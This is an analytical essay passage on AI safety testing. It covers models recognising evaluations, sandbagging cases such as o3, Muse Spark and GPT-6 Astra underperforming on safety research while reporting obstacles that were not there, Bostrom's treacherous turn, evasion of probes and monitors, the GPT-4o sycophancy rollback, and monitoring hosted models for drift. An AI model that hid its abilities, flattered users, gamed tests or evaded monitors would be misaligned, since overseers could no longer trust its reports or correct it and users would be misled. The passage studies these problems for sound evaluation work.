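Much of the improvement is probably real, unless these scenarios are far easier to recognise as tests than those in Anthropic's audits. Suppose Mythos 5.1 recognised 35% of the scenarios, as it did in the audits, and never failed in those. Its overall failure rate of 21% would then imply a 32% failure rate in the rest (0.21/0.65). If Mythos 5.2 also failed in 32% of the scenarios it didn't recognise, it would have to recognise about 90% of them to score 3.1% overall, more than twice its 43% in the audits. The scenarios might be that much easier to recognise, since few real tasks require a model to break out of its sandbox.

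### Experiments that change awareness

The best way to find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to change how likely the model is to think it's being tested, while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by telling the model, in one added sentence, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The task was a honeypot, which tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the sentence and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

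The 34% may still understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats in real use, because the model could have recognised some of those attempts as tests without being told. If it did so in half of them, and cheated in 7% of that half, it cheated in 61% of the other half. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. The added sentence may also have hinted at what the tester wanted.

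Researchers can also reduce a model's awareness of being tested by suppressing a pattern of internal activity associated with tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a discussion thread, quotes a system card that describes Anthropic's attempt with Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing one such pattern made the model voice less suspicion and misbehave moderately more often, though still less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without any intervention. Random changes had much smaller effects, so disturbing the model's activity doesn't explain the result on its own. But suppressing other patterns associated with tests also had little effect, which makes it harder to say what the first pattern represents.

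Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often the six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar programming work for real users. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed the test's purpose. When they guessed instead that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick.

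This compared attempts, so the guess may not have caused the whole difference, and the test tasks only approximately matched the real ones. Still, it shows that a tester can't simply multiply every failure rate by 1/(1 − a). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A buyer could therefore use the test to choose between models, but not to learn how often either would ignore a warning.

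A model may behave better under test because it is hiding something or because it is trying to please the tester. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found support for the second explanation. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, strengthening internal patterns linked to sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear) increased evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening patterns linked to scheming. Sycophancy is less alarming than scheming, but it may make test scores just as misleading.

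### Underperforming on purpose

A model can pass a rule-out evaluation by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model can complete 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognises 80% of them as tests and deliberately fails those. It would score 8%, and a company with a cut-off of 10% would release it with ordinary safeguards. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers both models that sandbag on human instructions and models that choose to, for example to improve their chances of deployment.

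In one of Apollo's tests, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3 misbehaved in 1.7% of attempts late in its capability training and in 10.8% by the time OpenAI deployed it. They also ran a version in which a low score would block deployment. Reasoning about being evaluated increased during capability training only in the version that rewarded underperformance, so the model wasn't simply thinking more about tests in general. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo later saw Meta's Muse Spark underperform to preserve its deployment.

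A more recent case is harder to interpret. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-6 Astra safety research to do, they noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as capability research. According to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capability research. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half.

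Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that this was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. Whatever the reason, a tester who used only the safety description would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third.

METR had used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, partly to check whether the model was strategically underperforming, and judged that unlikely. That check works best if a model writes down its decision to underperform. In most of the sessions that first worried OpenAI, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

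### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), long before any model could recognise a test. He considered a plan to keep an advanced AI in a controlled environment, watch how it behaves and release it if it behaves well. A system with bad aims would behave as well there as one with good aims if it could see that bad behaviour would lead people to correct it or keep it confined. It would have reason to hide its real aims until people could no longer stop it. Bostrom called the resulting change in behaviour the "treacherous turn".

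Evidence changes the odds between two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has bad aims, and that a model with good aims would never fail. If a model with bad aims would recognise every test and pass it, 1,000 clean trials leave the chance at 5%. If it would fail to recognise a tenth of the tests, and fail 1% of those, it would have about a 37% chance of a clean record, and a clean record would lower the chance of bad aims to 1.9%. If it would recognise none of the tests, and fail 1% of them, a clean record would practically rule out bad aims. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for a system that almost never mistakes a test for real use.

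Test recognition also undermines claims about a whole class of AI systems based on the ones already tested. Bostrom warned that even if each generation of AI has behaved better than the last, the trend could reverse once systems can understand why good behaviour benefits them. A long record from weaker systems might therefore be poor evidence about the first system that understands this. Redwood Research similarly argues that, in current practice, a clean audit provides little reassurance if models often recognise audits and can hide bad aims when they do.

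One reply is that training is gradual, so a model can't suddenly become a perfect deceiver, and researchers can examine intermediate versions, as they did with o3. But signs of deception can also disappear during training. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, o3's rate of falsification fell from 95.2% late in capability training to 0.7% at deployment. The share of attempts in which it reasoned about outside oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight and grading.

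Another reply is that weaker models will try to deceive people before they are good at it, and will get caught. METR partly relies on this argument. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because developers who can detect crude misbehaviour would probably also detect something worse. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems aren't gaming their tasks for any goal beyond the task itself. This counts against applying Bostrom's scenario to today's models, but it may not hold for their successors.

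METR says it could become more worried if a future model shows far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to evade detection. This is a problem for certificates that cap the number of detected failures, since better behaviour and better concealment both lower the count.

Internal evidence could separate the two, and is the most promising reply in principle because it doesn't depend on the model's outward behaviour. But nobody has a probe that detects bad aims in general. Developers could also make this evidence unreliable by training a model until the probe stops reacting, because the model may learn to evade the probe without changing its aims.

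### Remedies

Making tests more realistic lowers the share of items that a model recognises as tests. When that share is high, even a modest reduction helps a lot. If a model recognises 80% of the items instead of 90%, twice as many of them are informative. OpenAI builds some tests from real conversations with identifying details removed, but a language model has to simulate the responses of tools such as a file system, and inconsistencies can reveal that the setting is artificial. OpenAI warns that a test which seemed real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. A pass on an old test could therefore become weaker evidence for each new model, even if nobody has leaked the questions.

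Developers can largely avoid artificial tests by checking models in real use, much as fuel meters measure a car's consumption on the road. This works well for common faults, but very rare ones may take millions of uses to appear, and some failures are too serious to wait for. Safeguards that block bad actions also hide what the model would have done without them. OpenAI therefore uses AI agents to search for rare failures, with the agents changing the task after each attempt. These searches can find faults that a fixed test misses, but they don't estimate how often those faults occur in ordinary use.

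Inspecting internal states would be more useful if developers reported how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives a rate of awareness but little or no estimate of this effect. A developer could publish the failure rate with the test-related patterns active, with them suppressed, and, as a control, with random changes made instead. If the first two rates were close, the tester would have some reason to trust the ordinary score. A large difference would give a rough idea of the error, though suppression may be incomplete or have side effects.

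Outside testers need much more access to do this themselves. METR says a traditional test before release can't establish whether training has merely made models better at evading a company's monitors. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from the inside. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

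## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: passed tests and a withdrawn release

A test can also miss a fault that nobody designed it to find. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for very personal advice. OpenAI explained the failure briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more fully on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

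### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI updates GPT-4o by training the existing model further. In the last stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI sets the weight of each.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made sycophancy worse.

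A small shift in weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, using invented scores, that the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 1.0. With weights of 70% and 30%, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.85 to 0.72. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.75, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

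### What the release tests covered

The update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also included questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

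OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between a few people's impressions and good results everywhere else. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

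No release test or threshold covered sycophancy, the property that had changed. OpenAI had known about the risk for some time. Its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process.

The A/B test was also poor evidence because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had been trained on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look better without being better.

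A basic sycophancy test wouldn't have been hard to build. A tester could ask the same factual questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user, and count how often the model changes a correct answer. This would miss subtler forms of sycophancy, such as encouraging someone's anger, but it would at least have given the uneasy testers a measurement to consider alongside the A/B results.

### Withdrawal and repairs

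OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was fast, but it depended on users being able to notice the fault within a weekend. A rise in dangerous answers from one in a million to three in a million might have gone unnoticed for months. OpenAI gave no figures in either report for the size of the A/B test or the rise in sycophancy, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning signs were.

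OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions could be enough to block one, even if the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also planned an optional early trial for some updates. Impressions are harder to audit than scores, but they were the only part of the release process that detected the fault in the April update.

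OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It now promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

### One name, several models

Researchers had already shown that a model could change considerably while keeping the same name. In 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 became more cautious, answering 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%.

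The result that drew most attention was a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime, so the fall in accuracy reflected a change in behaviour and was no evidence of a lost ability.

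Chen and colleagues later revised the test and reported a fall from 84.0% to 51.1%, so the March version may have been doing more than guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with small factors, which are easier to spot, and this might explain part of the difference.

Their objection was stronger for programming. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With those marks removed, the share instead rose from 52% to 70%. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

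The distinction between ability and behaviour matters for certificates in two ways. A certificate that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests is about behaviour, so it can become false even if the model learns nothing new. A rule-out evaluation can fail if later training brings out an ability that the model already had but didn't show in the test.

An average score can also hide changes in both directions. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

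### How often hosted models change now

The problem has outlasted those versions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-5 with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas, using the API, the connection through which software reaches a model. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark had recorded roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful ones. In October, under the same model name, that ratio was roughly reversed.

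Each comparison uses only 14 opening prompts, but GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two rounds, so a difference in procedure is an unlikely explanation. The model's API name ended in "latest", which lets OpenAI attach it to a new version.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that testing through the API can be a poor substitute for testing the product. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT interface as through the API. A tester who monitors only the API may therefore miss a change that affects most users, or report a change that does not affect them.

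To find out how often hosted models change, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 of them every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first token of its answer and looked for lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year, and none among OpenAI's 19 models. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the changes, though their users might have expected more stability because the weights are public.

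This method can't show what changed or whether it matters for safety. One of the suspected changes was probably a superficial difference in how the software splits text into tokens. The method also counted only large shifts, so the true number of changes may be higher.

A newer method works even when a provider doesn't reveal probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. The model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in its weights can make one clearly more likely. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in eight of 53 hosted models. In one case the hosting company, Together AI, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion, and had said so in its public changelog.

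Sometimes a system's behaviour changes without its provider knowing. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### What a re-test can detect

Detecting that a model has changed is much easier than detecting that it has become less safe. Suppose a certified model fails on 0.1% of requests, and an update triples that to 0.3%. A tester runs 1,000 fresh trials and raises an alarm at three or more failures. The expected number of failures, λ, is 1 before the update and 3 after it. The chance of an alarm is approximately

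1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2),

which is 8% for the unchanged model and 58% for the worse one. A single re-test therefore misses the change about two times in five.

Repeating the test every month would catch the change within three months about 92% of the time. But an unchanged model would have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in three months, and a 63% chance in a year.

Pooling the results before deciding works better, because the tester can raise the threshold as the number of trials grows.

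| Trials pooled | Alarm at | Detects a rise to 0.3% | False alarm at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 failures | 58% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 6 failures | 88% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 9 failures | 96% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 16 failures | 99.8% | 5% |

The table assumes that every pooled trial comes from after the change. If the tester always pools the latest three monthly tests, the first pool after the update includes two tests from before it. The chance of an alarm is then only 38%, lower than with the latest test alone. It rises to 70% a month later and 88% the month after.

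A running score called CUSUM, introduced in 1954, reduces this problem. In this example, the tester adds 1.1 for each failure, subtracts 2 for each 1,000 trials, and resets the score to zero whenever it falls below zero. At the old failure rate the score tends to fall by 0.9 a month, so it stays near zero. At the new rate it tends to rise by 1.3 a month until it crosses the alarm level. Without the reset, a long run with few failures could push the score so far below zero that it would hide a new fault. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also accumulates evidence over time, but looks for any change in a hosted model's answers rather than for failures.

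An alarm should usually lead to a larger test before anyone withdraws a certificate. If the failure rate triples in one month out of ten, only about 44% of the alarms from single 1,000-trial tests will be genuine.

These figures also depend on testing the right property in the right setting. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on harmful medical advice. The models became more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but in a preliminary run, a score averaged over seven properties had not changed.

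One of the two models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until the training data were 90% harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A customer who switches reasoning off to save money could therefore get behaviour that re-tests in the default setting had not shown. Both models were small and Kaplan induced their faults on purpose, so the effect may differ in commercial models.

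Kaplan also recommends testing an unchanged model twice to see how much its results vary by chance. Chen and colleagues had done something similar with GPT-3.5, which changed 27% of its answers to opinion-poll questions between March and June 2023, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% when they ran the same version twice.

### When a certificate should lapse

The simplest rule is a fixed expiry date. It is cheap to administer and nobody has to detect changes to the model, though the holder must pay for a renewal even if nothing has changed. Its weakness is that the model can change before the certificate expires. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, was released and withdrawn in less than a week. If changes occur independently at an average rate of 0.86 a year, a hosted model has a 92% chance of changing at least once during a three-year certificate like FIDO's.

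Ending the certificate after any change closes that gap but has serious drawbacks. Certificates could end often, since OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and small changes to software or hardware can also alter a model's answers. A provider might delay a useful security fix to avoid losing its certificate. The rule also depends on the provider declaring changes or someone else detecting them. It doesn't cover cases where the model stays the same but its users change, such as when a hospital's patients change.

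A size limit, like the EU's computing threshold for modified models, would save a lot of testing by exempting minor updates. But a change that looks small can still do harm, as the April update did even though OpenAI expected it to be subtle. A limit based on behaviour would, like the FDA's change control plans, guard only against changes in what somebody had chosen to measure, and in early 2025 that might not have included sycophancy.

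If the certificate lapses only when monitoring raises an alarm, the provider can update freely as long as the monitored results stay good. Someone has to pay for continuous testing and investigate false alarms. The first users after a bad update bear the risk until the alarm is raised, which may never happen if the failure is rare or nobody monitors for it. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep its answers to them constant, although inconsistencies elsewhere might expose this.

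Combining these rules seems better than relying on any one of them. The provider would re-test each declared change before release, and an outsider would monitor the model for undeclared ones. Hourly monitoring costs well under a dollar per model per year with the method that uses probabilities, and the newer method costs about the same on inexpensive models. A suspected change would trigger the full safety tests. The fixed expiry date would remain, mainly to prompt a review of whether those tests still cover the right properties.

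The rules for renewal should also allow for emergencies. If any change ended a certificate, GPT-4o would have lost its certificate when OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night, and the return to the previous version on Monday would also have counted as a change. A certifier could allow temporary fixes for a few days and let a provider restore a certified version without a new assessment, provided that the restored version uses the same instructions and filters it was tested with.
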